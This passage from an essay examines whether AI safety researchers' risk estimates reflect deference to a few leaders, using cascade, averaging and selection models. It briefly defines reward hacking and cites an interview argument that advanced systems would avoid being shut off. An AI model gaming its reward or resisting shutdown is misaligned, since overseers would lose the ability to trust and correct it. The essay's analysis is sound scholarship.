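Publishing outside journals would matter less if other teams regularly checked the results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share citing an outside check could be as high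 as 28%. The measure is harsh, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. The pilot had no comparison group from the rest of AI research, so it can't show that alignment research is worse.

### What insiders say about deference

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports on 17 interviews with people in the community between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the field's mistakes, four people said that its members don't think enough for themselves. Some of them thought members were too willing to adopt the views of a small elite, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Turner spoke of "hero worship". Another interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer without realising it.

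Eight people called the field too insular, and nine worried that it relied too much on abstract arguments, particularly those in Yudkowsky's early essays and *Superintelligence*. Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work by arguing that MIRI did most of it before there were capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

We can't estimate how many researchers see a problem from the four out of 17 who mentioned one. The question was open-ended, so the other 13 may have agreed without thinking to mention it. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, and all of them accepted at least to some degree that AI posed an existential risk. Nobody from MIRI took part, although the interviewer approached several staff members. This is a serious gap because many of the complaints were about MIRI. And if Jorgensen is right, interviews are a poor way to find deference, because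 the people who defer most would not report it.

The interviews also contain evidence that the community does not hold a single view. The interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven people accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned AI system takes over, two explicitly rejected it, and others worried more about instability, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions.

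### Warnings before the community existed

People were discussing machines more capable than humans early in the history of computing. This makes it hard to believe Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and now criticises it, who told Hendrix that without its ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about human-level AI today. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, warned in a 1960 essay that "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer (quoted in Wang 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at designing machines would build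 still better ones. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Yudkowsky was born in 1979, so he can't have been the source of these warnings. But the three men weren't independent of one another. Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Turing and Wiener both took the image of machines in control from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, which fits Huang's theory that people in the industry get their fears from science fiction. None of the three had a machine that could be tested, and none gave a probability. Their warnings show that intelligent people can arrive at the worry without LessWrong, but add little evidence that it is correct.

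Russell came to the subject through a conventional academic career and was already a leading AI researcher when he founded his centre at Berkeley, so he is a better example of independence than someone who came to it through Yudkowsky's fiction. The centre was less independent, since Coefficient Giving gave it $5.6 million over two years when it opened.

The growth of safety teams in companies and governments is harder to interpret. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, industry accounts for 26% of the non-grant events from 2024 to 2026, government for 24% and independent researchers for 29%. These proportions are rough because the dataset's author searched recent years more thoroughly than early ones. Many of the new teams also grew out of the old community. Concern about AI safety helped motivate the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Daniel Filan, one of the FAR.AI interviewees, compared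 this to climate campaigners founding the three biggest oil companies.

These teams are therefore poor evidence that the concern arose separately, but they mean that the people who first raised it no longer control the field. Yudkowsky, for example, had no say when OpenAI launched a large alignment programme in 2023 and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, or when it disbanded the programme within a year.

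### Vocabulary, agendas and probabilities

People can use Yudkowsky's terms without sharing his forecast. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's general outlook to him and Bostrom, but traces its technical agenda to a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper set out five problems, including harmful side effects and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. An engineer could work on all five problems without forming an opinion about extinction.

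The research agenda has moved a long way from MIRI's. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* recorded only nine events for 2005 to 2013, and two-thirds of them were foundational theory or strategy. By 2024 to 2026 that share had fallen to 6%, and technical work, most of it on real models, had reached about 60%. The mathematical theory of agents, MIRI's speciality, has nearly vanished from the record.

Yudkowsky also seems to have had less influence on researchers' estimates of the risk than on their vocabulary. Some FAR.AI interviewees thought he was too confident of disaster, and prominent researchers' estimates of its probability range from about 10% to nearly 100%. If they were simply copying him, their estimates would be much closer together. Later surveys cover the field more fully.

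Researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky could still be influenced by him. Suppose a researcher would have put the risk at 1% after reading only technical papers. Instead, she reads Yudkowsky first, decides that 99% is absurd, and settles on 15%. Her estimate is 84 percentage points below his and she feels independent, but it is 15 times what it would have been. The spread of estimates can't rule out this kind of influence.

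Definitions can have a similar effect. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that people often define the field as wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. On that definition, someone who makes hiring software less biased doesn't work in AI safety, so a survey of "AI safety researchers" would leave out many of the people least focused on catastrophe, even if it reported its respondents' views accurately.

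### Money and voices on the other side

The objection that a few rich donors pay for AI safety also applies to efforts to stop AI regulation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that the network started with $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and figures at OpenAI, and aimed to defeat candidates who favour stricter rules. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes blocking state AI laws as one of the goals. The initial $100 million is more than half the total value of the individual AI safety grants that the dataset attributes to Coefficient Giving.

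Sledge tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). According to a summary of the analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that supports regulation, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost his race. These totals include both networks' money, so opponents of regulation spent less than the figures above.

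Leading the Future also has a disclosure problem. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke election rules. That is at least as troubling as Ahmed's account of forum users playing down their ties to effective altruism.

AI super PACs' spending didn't win much agreement. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans they backed lost in November. Their donors also don't necessarily believe that AI is safe, since a donor can fear superintelligence and still think that fifty sets of state laws are a bad way to deal with it. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company supplied much of Leading the Future's funding, yet OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

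The loudest people who dismiss the danger are also a small group. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips, Sacks advises the president, and each man has a far larger audience than any alignment researcher. But many sceptics have no such stake. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, rejects the movement's vision of the future and wants AI research to concentrate on practical problems. He complained to Hendrix that this work lacks the money and coherence of the other side, which he said spends $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress alone.

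Companies also influence what their own researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get through review. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are two people's accounts of one company, but if they are accurate, some of the evidence for the danger goes unpublished.

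## How can deference to a few people mislead a whole community?

Sensible people who rely on one another's judgment can adopt a mistaken view and keep it, even when they have enough evidence between them to correct it. But deference often serves people well, so even if many alignment researchers took their estimates of existential risk from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, those estimates might be about right.

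### Copying the people ahead

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and so stop adding their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly and nobody minds standing out.

To apply their basic model to AI risk, suppose people decide one after another whether the risk is serious enough to work on. At the start, there is a 50% chance that it is. Each person studies the question alone and forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. Each also sees what everyone before them decided, but not why.

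1. Ann's impression is that the risk is serious. She has nothing else to go on, so she joins the field.
2. Bob can infer Ann's impression from her choice. If his own is the same, he joins too. If it is the opposite, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees that both of them joined, but her own impression is that the risk isn't serious. That cancels Ann's and leaves only Bob's choice. He may have joined on a coin toss, but it is more likely that he thought the risk was serious. Carol works out a 57% chance that it is, and joins.
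4. Dan knows that Carol would have joined whatever her impression was, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and joins too, as does everyone after him.

Even after a thousand people have joined, the field rests only on Ann's judgement and perhaps Bob's, though it seems to rest on a thousand. Someone who sees only the choices should put the chance that the risk is serious at about 75%, the same as after Bob joined. If the thousand had instead compared their first impressions, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

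Mistaken cascades are common in this model. If people's impressions are right 70% of the time, the group ends up wrong about 25% of the time, and if they are right 60% of the time, the group is wrong about 37% of the time. Cascades also start early, and the chance that ten people decide without starting one is below one in a thousand.

The outcome depends heavily on the order in which people decide. If the first two people think the risk is serious and the next two don't, everybody joins, but if the same four people decide in the opposite order, nobody does. A cascade could therefore explain why the alignment community fears AI, but it could equally explain why most AI researchers once ignored the danger.

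People also behave this way outside the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research on transplant patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. In an experiment, professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices over their own information.

A respected first speaker can make a group's judgment worse. Suppose Ann's impressions are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. Ann's impression always outweighs Bob's, so he copies her, and so does everyone else. The group is now right 71% of the time, whereas it would have been right 75% of the time if Ann had been no better than the others, because her small advantage means the group loses Bob's opinion. Some courts guard against this by having junior judges vote first, a practice that the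 2021 survey traces back to the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel.

Overconfident people can help a community. If Bob trusts his own impression too much, he acts on it instead of tossing a coin, so Carol learns what he thought. Someone who stubbornly warned about AI in 2005, when hardly anyone else did, was at least adding an opinion of their own, unlike the people who later copied the warning.

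Cascades are also fragile. Everyone knows that the crowd's choice rests on very little evidence, so one piece of public evidence, even if it is slightly weaker than a single person's impression, can make people think for themselves again. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a village in New Mexico where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. They also calculated that when individual impressions are right 75% of the time, a group of 1,000 ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. One piece of public evidence raises this to 86% on average, and ten raise it to 98%.

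If fear of extinction began as a cascade, public experiments on AI systems should have given people many chances to drop it. This is somewhat reassuring, but only to the extent that the experiments are relevant to extinction risk and people would have noticed contrary results.

The model also assumes that people see only a yes or a no from those before them. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that cascades usually don't form when people can choose from a continuous range, because even a slight private doubt changes a person's answer and later people can detect it. Alignment researchers publish probabilities and long arguments, which makes a pure cascade in p(doom) unlikely. Deciding whether to take a job, fund a project or sign a petition is much closer to Ann's yes-or-no choice.

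### Averaging around a hub

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of how people repeatedly adjust their estimates after hearing those of others. Everyone starts with an estimate, such as a p(doom), and divides their trust between themselves and the people they listen to, in shares that add up to 1. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to, using the shares as weights.

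The shares form a matrix, with one row for each listener and one column for each person they might listen to. If the network is connected and doesn't get stuck in a cycle, everybody eventually arrives at the same number, which is an average of the starting opinions weighted by each person's influence. These weights are an eigenvector of the matrix. A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, each multiplied by the trust that listener gives them, so the same amount of trust adds more influence when it comes from an influential listener.

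Take a community with one hub and many followers. Each follower puts 0.8 on their own view and 0.2 on the hub's. The hub puts 0.9 on its own view and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the followers. Call the hub's influence h, so that the followers together have 1 − h. Then:

h = 0.9h + 0.2(1 − h)

0.1h = 0.2(1 − h)

h = 2/3

Each follower trusts their own view four times as much as the hub's, but the hub still ends up with two thirds of the influence. Suppose the hub starts with a p(doom) of 90% and the followers average 10%.

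| Round | Hub | Average follower |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 82% | 26% |
| 2 | 76% | 37% |
| 5 | 68% | 54% |
| 10 | 64% | 62% |
| In the end | 63% | 63% |

Each follower moves only a little towards the hub's opinion at a time, but then consults the hub again and treats its opinion as fresh evidence. The hub's estimate also moves, from 90% to 63%, so whoever is at the hub can honestly say they listened. With 100 followers, averaging everyone's starting estimates would have given about 11%.

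The hub would still have two thirds of the influence with a million followers, because its share doesn't depend on their number. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2007) proved that if people start with independent estimates that are right on average, a growing crowd converges on the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the leader's errors continue to affect the consensus however large the crowd gets. If each person's starting estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, a simple average of the hub and 100 followers is typically off by about 1 point. Giving the hub two thirds of the weight raises that error to nearly 7 points.

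The hub's influence depends as much on how much it trusts its followers as on how much they trust it. If the followers cut their trust in the hub from 0.2 to 0.02 and the hub cut its trust in them from 0.1 to 0.01, the hub would still have two thirds of the influence. If the followers' trust stayed at 0.2 and the hub raised its trust in them to 0.4, its share would fall to one third.

Influence can also be hard to see. Golub and Jackson describe a line of people in which each person gives a weight of 0.9 to the view of the person in front and 0.1 to the view of the person behind. If the person at the front gives 0.9 to their own view, they have eight ninths of the influence in a long line, even though only one other person listens to them. Surveying alignment researchers on whether they follow Yudkowsky could similarly miss a great deal of his influence if it reached them through friends,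 courses and colleagues.

Giving one person a lot of weight isn't always a mistake, because some people know more. With 100 followers, two thirds of the weight would be the right share for a hub whose typical error was about 14 times smaller than a follower's. With more followers, the hub would need a larger advantage to justify the same share. Judging whether any of the community's leaders has such an advantage requires looking at their forecasting records.

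Newcomers who have no opinion make the problem worse. In a variant of the model that Wolitzky describes in *The DeGroot Learning Model* (2022), only some people start with an opinion. The rest adopt the opinion of the nearest person in the network who has one, before the averaging starts. The first person to reach a group of newcomers therefore has their opinion weighted as if the whole group had held it independently. According to *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), even a network that would otherwise combine everyone's information may then reflect only a fraction of it. A student who first learns about AI risk in a campus reading group is in roughly the same position as these newcomers.

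The basic model doesn't fit the alignment community very well. Real people change whom they trust, and they run experiments between conversations. The model also ends in agreement, but prominent researchers still disagree widely after many years of argument. Agreement may just take time, or the model can be changed so that people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, which can split a group into camps. But then both consensus and lasting disagreement fit the model, so neither is much evidence that people are averaging their opinions.

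### How many opinions are there in a hundred?

A survey of 100 researchers may contain much less information than 100 separate judgements. Suppose all their estimates are equally accurate and each pair's errors have the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and 1 means that everybody makes the same error. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent experts would be as informative as a group of correlated ones. In the simplest case, where n people's opinions count equally, the effective number of opinions is:

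n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from comparing two averages. If one person's estimate has variance V (the average squared error), the average of m independent estimates has variance V/m. The average of n correlated estimates has variance V(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the shared part of the error doesn't cancel. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

For 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, the calculation is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

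| Correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the errors of any two respondents have correlation r, the effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/r, however many people are asked. At a correlation of 0.3, the limit is about 3.3, so going from 100 respondents to 1,000 adds almost nothing. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called this result surprising. Adding one sceptic from a different field can provide more information than adding hundreds of respondents from the same field.

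Nobody knows the value of r for the alignment community, and 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring r would take many questions with known answers, whereas extinction is a single event that hasn't happened. We also can't infer r from the level of agreement, since people can agree because they are all correct, as when a hundred people look out of the window and report rain.

Correlated errors don't prove that anyone copied. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modelled agreement between judges and found that the correlation between the cues they rely on is a central factor. Two doctors who read the same blood test will tend to agree even if they never speak. If the laboratory mixed up the samples, they will both be wrong. Alignment researchers who read the same dozen papers could be in the same situation, as could chip executives who look at the same sales figures.

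In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined real expert panels' forecasts with known outcomes and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Dependence between the experts' central estimates made panels worse on one measure of accuracy and better on another. The formula is a good reason to distrust a simple count of how many experts agree, but it can't show that a closely connected group is wrong.

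### Followers who would agree anyway

In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks when a second believer gives an outsider more reason to believe something. He imagines a guru whose followers blindly adopt all of the guru's opinions. Each follower is therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement gives the outsider no further reason to believe what the guru says.

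The proof uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a guru would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it turns even odds into 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. A blind follower would then agree with the guru whether or not the claim is true, so the follower's agreement leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

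A follower's agreement with a guru can be worthless as evidence even if she often disagrees with him. Suppose she accepts only 60% of what he says, but is equally likely to accept his true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Her agreement counts as evidence only if she is more likely to accept a claim when it is true than when it is false. If she accepts 90% of his true claims and 50% of his false ones, her agreement raises the odds that a claim is true from 4 to 1 (80%) to 7.2 to 1 (about 88%).

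This is a better test of independence than asking whether people got an idea from Yudkowsky. Ruth, in the earlier example, got her argument from an essay but checked it, whereas Daniel would have believed it whether it was right or wrong. Goldman accepts that a person can add evidence either by reaching the conclusion by a separate route or by looking for flaws in the guru's reasons that the guru missed.

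Alignment researchers can disagree with Yudkowsky often and still be anchored to his views, so pointing to their disagreement, as people commonly do, doesn't fully answer critics. The disagreement is reassuring if researchers reject his poorly supported claims and keep the well-supported ones. But if they merely lower his estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom), their own estimates could still depend on his.

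### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" is a rough test of these ideas because it gave few new arguments for its startling conclusion. If people responded only to arguments, it should have changed very few minds.

Garfinkel wrote most of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) after reading the post "Death with Dignity", because he was concerned that people were more frightened than they needed to be. He suspected that this was partly due to excessive deference, either directly or through "deference cascades", and he worried most about newcomers, who may not know how widely opinions vary. His own estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low to middle single-digit percentages. In a later comment, he argued that the reaction to "Death with Dignity" showed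 the power of deference, because the post had no substantial new arguments and he couldn't imagine a similar one by anybody else having nearly as much impact.

That is a reasonable inference, but the evidence is thin. Garfinkel had seen the discussion and heard some worrying anecdotes, but he had no figures for what people believed before and after the post. A post can cause a lot of distress and debate without changing anyone's estimate. Some readers may also have had good reason to revise their estimates. If an engineer who has spent twenty years trying to save a bridge announces that it can't be done, that is evidence even without her calculations, though its strength depends on how often she has been right before.

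Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference. Garfinkel himself pointed out that Yudkowsky has often warned against deferring too much and has spent an enormous amount of time explaining his views, which allows people to judge them on their merits. Within about two months, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of arguments for his pessimism. Christiano replied with a list of points on which he agreed and disagreed, which is roughly the response one would hope for from discerning followers.

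Commenters on Garfinkel's post also showed a good deal of independence. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, thought Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident but disagreed about how to respond. Ngo called Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He recommended correcting for the overconfidence and then giving Yudkowsky's outlook considerable weight, mainly as a guide to which ideas deserve attention. On this view, it matters little whether Yudkowsky's confidence in a particular claim should be 90% or 45%.

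Shah replied that the numbers can matter enormously. He took Yudkowsky's probability of doom to be around 99.99%. If that is right, preventing an engineered pandemic from causing extinction matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't cause extinction first. At Shah's own figure of below 50%, such work loses less than half its value. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's number would therefore make very different grants from one who adopted only his list of worries. Shah is more convincing, at least for people who have to divide a budget.

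Ngo also argued that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this was better evidence about him than Garfinkel's examples of his mistakes. By Goldman's standard, the shift counts in Yudkowsky's favour if they checked his arguments or watched his predictions come true, but not if they moved because people they respected had moved. In that case, citing the shift as a reason to trust him more would start another round of averaging.

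Prominent researchers were willing to contradict Yudkowsky publicly in the thread, but Garfinkel was worried about the people who never comment, and the thread can't show what they were thinking.

### Reporting independent impressions

One remedy is for people to report two numbers. The first is their independent impression, which is what they would believe from the arguments and evidence alone. The second is the belief they act on, after taking other people's opinions into account.

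Suppose a researcher's own reading suggests a 5% chance of extinction this century, but colleagues she respects say 30%, so she settles on 15%. If she publishes only the 15%, a reader who averages it with her colleagues' estimates counts the colleagues twice and loses most of what she found out. If she also publishes the 5%, the reader can count each person's own estimate once and decide how much weight to give it.

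Sharing their own impressions would help people in the first two models. In the cascade, Carol joined the field despite her own negative impression. If she had also announced that impression, Dan would have had one more piece of information, and enough such announcements would eventually have corrected a mistaken crowd. In the network, people could average the original opinions instead of repeatedly hearing the hub's. For the same reason, groups should collect estimates before a discussion and let junior members speak first.

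Ngo pointed out that people who publish their own impressions will tend to look rash beside those who quietly adjust towards the consensus. If readers then judge everyone by the same public record, they will defer to the quieter people, who are themselves deferring to others. The original thinkers lose influence, although everybody was relying on them for information. The comparison would be fairer if people said whether their estimates were their own impressions or had been adjusted towards the consensus.

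Reporting independent impressions separately can't remove every shared influence. Someone who has spent ten years among people who fear AI can't simply set aside what they absorbed, just as the subjects in Vavova's thought experiment couldn't tell whether the video had primed them. Even an honest impression may rest on the same few papers as everyone else's, so a survey of independent impressions would still need people with different training and reading.

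### What newcomers should do

Newcomers should still defer to some extent. Someone who has spent a weekend on AI risk would be foolish to ignore people who have studied it for years, and Garfinkel calls some deference reasonable, especially for those who haven't yet examined the arguments closely. Deference also saves time, since a biologist deciding whether to change careers can't first redo two decades of work on alignment.

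Even in a cascade, copying makes sense for the person who does it. Carol has a 57% chance of being right if she follows Ann and Bob, and only 43% if she follows her own impression. But her copying leaves Dan and everyone after him worse off, because they never learn what she thought. She can avoid most of this harm by saying openly that she joined the field because Ann and Bob had.

Garfinkel suggested that newcomers give weight to the average view of intelligent people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. This would be better than relying on Yudkowsky alone, though he still thought it far from ideal. Some of those people deserve more weight than others, and people who choose to spend years on AI risk may be those who already found it alarming.

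## Does the filter on who stays make the case look stronger than it is?

People who spend years on AI risk have usually heard more of the arguments than people who dismiss it, and most of them are worried. The economist Philip Trammell explained in a blog post why it may be a mistake to conclude from this that the arguments convince anyone who studies them properly. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reproduces the post for readers of LessWrong.

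Trammell imagines people who come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of philanthropic money, or that Sikhism is true. They hear a first round of arguments, and each person judges its strength with some random error, so some people will be impressed by a weak argument and some will be unimpressed by a strong one. Those who aren't impressed drop out. The rest put their objections to a believer, who answers with a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people who have heard all the arguments may be believers, even if the claim is false, because only people who liked the early arguments hear the later ones.

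### A thousand hearers

Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a case made in five rounds, and each person has a 60% chance of accepting each round they hear.

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 600 | 360 | 240 |
| 3 | 360 | 216 | 144 |
| 4 | 216 | 130 | 86 |
| 5 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

About 130 of the 1,000 people hear the whole case and 78 accept it, so 60% of the fully informed are believers. If all 1,000 had heard every round, with the same odds each time, about 78 would still have accepted all five, but they would be only 7.8% of the fully informed, and the rest would be sceptics.

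A 60% acceptance rate is plausible. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes interviews from early 2022 in which Vael Gates put two standard arguments for AI risk to 97 AI researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and 55 of the 95 people who responded called it valid at some point. The second was that such systems will have a reason to avoid being shut off, and 55 of 91 called that valid.

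The believers in the example also have good reason to feel that they win every argument. Whichever round a sceptic rejected, 60% of the people who heard it found it convincing, so a believer can truthfully tell her that most people who have considered her objection don't share it. Because the sceptics object to different rounds, no single objection has majority support, even though 92% of the original audience rejected one of the rounds.

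Whether those objections should defeat the claim depends on how the rounds are related. If the claim needs every round to hold, as with the five steps of the basic argument for AI risk, one sound objection weakens it a lot. If the rounds are five separate arguments for the same conclusion, a person who left after the first might have found the third convincing. If each argument had a 60% chance of convincing a person, only about 1% of people would reject all five, so the filter would be excluding people whom a later argument would have convinced.

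The example also treats everyone as equally easy to convince. If half the audience instead had a 90% chance of accepting each round and the other half had a 30% chance, the first round would still convince 600 people. But by the fifth, 328 of the 332 people still listening would come from the easily convinced half, and 89% of the fully informed would end up as believers, compared with 30% of those who started. People probably do vary in this way. In Gates's interviews, 44% of the academics accepted both arguments, compared with about 35% expected if a person's two answers were unrelated. But the arguments share some premises, which would explain part of the difference.

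The filter can work even if people don't leave over one particular argument. Charlie Steiner, replying to Noosphere89, suggested that they might sample all the arguments at different speeds and eventually get fed up with the whole subject. He didn't think this changed the result much.

### Sempere on AI risk

Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, applied Trammell's idea to the alignment community. He wrote that a small, intelligent group has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no group has put comparable effort into finding arguments that it isn't. In his account, someone whose first reaction is that the concern is nonsense will do something else instead of becoming a full-time dissident.

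Sempere quotes a discussion in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, about who might be leaving. Members mentioned neuroscientists who doubt that making neural networks bigger will be enough, machine-learning engineers who find progress slow, and policy specialists who expect things to turn out safe by default. If pressed for their reasons now, these people would probably give weak ones, and the alignment community would have good replies. The debate might be much closer if they spent several years developing those reasons.

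Sempere had also heard enthusiasts say that each newcomer has a "unique snowflake" reason for rejecting their theory, so they could convince each one, but only by talking to them individually. A believer who has practised answering all the objections then meets a series of sceptics who have one each. Sempere would rather gather all the evidence on both sides and weigh it once.

His other complaint was about social pressure. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about AI, and Sempere took this as a sign that leaders there treat short timelines and high risk as the rational view. His example was a dispute over how to estimate the risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, which tends to give lower numbers, and Soares had argued that this was biased. Sempere felt that people around him expected him to accept Soares's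 argument outright, when he wanted to give some weight to both that argument and Carlsmith's method.

He was also uneasy about a rationality camp for young people he had been involved in. He thought that taking people out of their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, whether true or false. An instructor told him that the camp had split from its parent organisation after 2019 and had tried to deal with these problems.

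There is little evidence for pressure. Sempere gives no figures on how much people's estimates rise when they move to the Bay Area. People who move there also meet many of the people building advanced AI, and may learn something from them. It would help to know whether the estimates fall again when people leave.

Sempere is frank about the essay's faults. He warns that putting a feeling into words can turn into rationalising it, and that he mixes controversial points with obvious ones. Much of the essay reacts to his own imperfect understanding of what people around MIRI and LessWrong believed between 2016 and 2019, views that perhaps nobody holds any more. He describes his opponent as partly "a Nuño of the past". He also worries that he may have made himself unable to learn from other people's direct arguments about AI, because he can always suspect that a filter produced them.

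His conclusion is fairly moderate. He gave a 40% chance that it would become possible and affordable to build advanced power-seeking AI by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. He thought estimates of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong, but he didn't think the difference from his own mattered much in practice. So even someone who thinks the filter is strong can arrive at a probability that would justify a great deal of alignment research.

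One commenter on the essay thought the filter mattered less than Sempere supposed, because the field is fairly old. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons for worry as reasons to relax, the commenter argued, the imbalance matters less when they are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. The commenter also thought the pressure to laugh at AI risk in the wider culture was stronger than the pressure to accept it in the Bay Area. The idea sounds like science fiction, and the commenter had needed time and like-minded company to consider it seriously at all.

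The point about pressure is persuasive, at least for 2023, when a researcher who feared extinction could expect ridicule in many places. The other point is weaker because the commenter conceded that the search for counterarguments had been shallow, like what people do to win a conversation at work or write a popular editorial. If so, the case for worry may have been developed much further than the case against it.

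### When being off-putting helps

1a3orn, the LessWrong writer who doubted whether the field was epistemically healthy, extended the model in an exchange that Noosphere89 quotes. If one of a movement's early arguments is especially bad, the people most likely to object to its later arguments will already have left, so those arguments will meet fewer objections. 1a3orn compared this to the emails in which fraudsters claim to be from Nigeria. The story is so implausible that suspicious people delete the email, and the fraudster deals only with people who might pay. A rude leader could have a similar effect, because fewer people will bother to read the leader's work, and followers can then point out that nobody has refuted it.

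In the example with 1,000 hearers, suppose the first round is so off-putting that only 20% accept it, while each later round still persuades 60%. Only 43 people now reach the fifth round, and the number who reject it falls from 52 to 17, leaving a third as many critics who know the whole case. But the number of believers also falls by two thirds, from 78 to 26. A fraudster benefits from this because people who would never fall for the scam waste his time, but a movement that wants researchers, donors and votes loses most of its potential recruits.

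1a3orn suggests that belief systems with this structure tend to survive, whether or not their members intend it. That makes the idea hard to test, because a group may also have strange beliefs and abrasive members without these helping it survive.

### Apologists and biologists

Christian apologists often feel that they have answered every common objection and that their opponents haven't heard the answers. The Samotsvety forecasters thought that libertarians and Marxists probably feel the same way. Sempere recalled that it took him some time to understand Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence and then to see why they fail. A reader who gave up halfway would have had no good reply to a priest who knew the proofs well.

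In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 73% accepted or leaned towards atheism, but about 72% of those who specialised in religion accepted or leaned towards theism. The specialists may know better arguments, but religious people are also more likely to choose the subject, and their existing beliefs affect how they judge what they read. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, cites research in which theists responded more favourably to arguments for God's existence and atheists to arguments against it.

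Comparing newcomers with veterans can help separate the two explanations. If studying the arguments made people theists, professors who specialise in philosophy of religion should be theists more often than their graduate students. In the PhilPapers data they are theists less often, which suggests that most of the selection happens when people enter the field. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two groups also belong to different generations.

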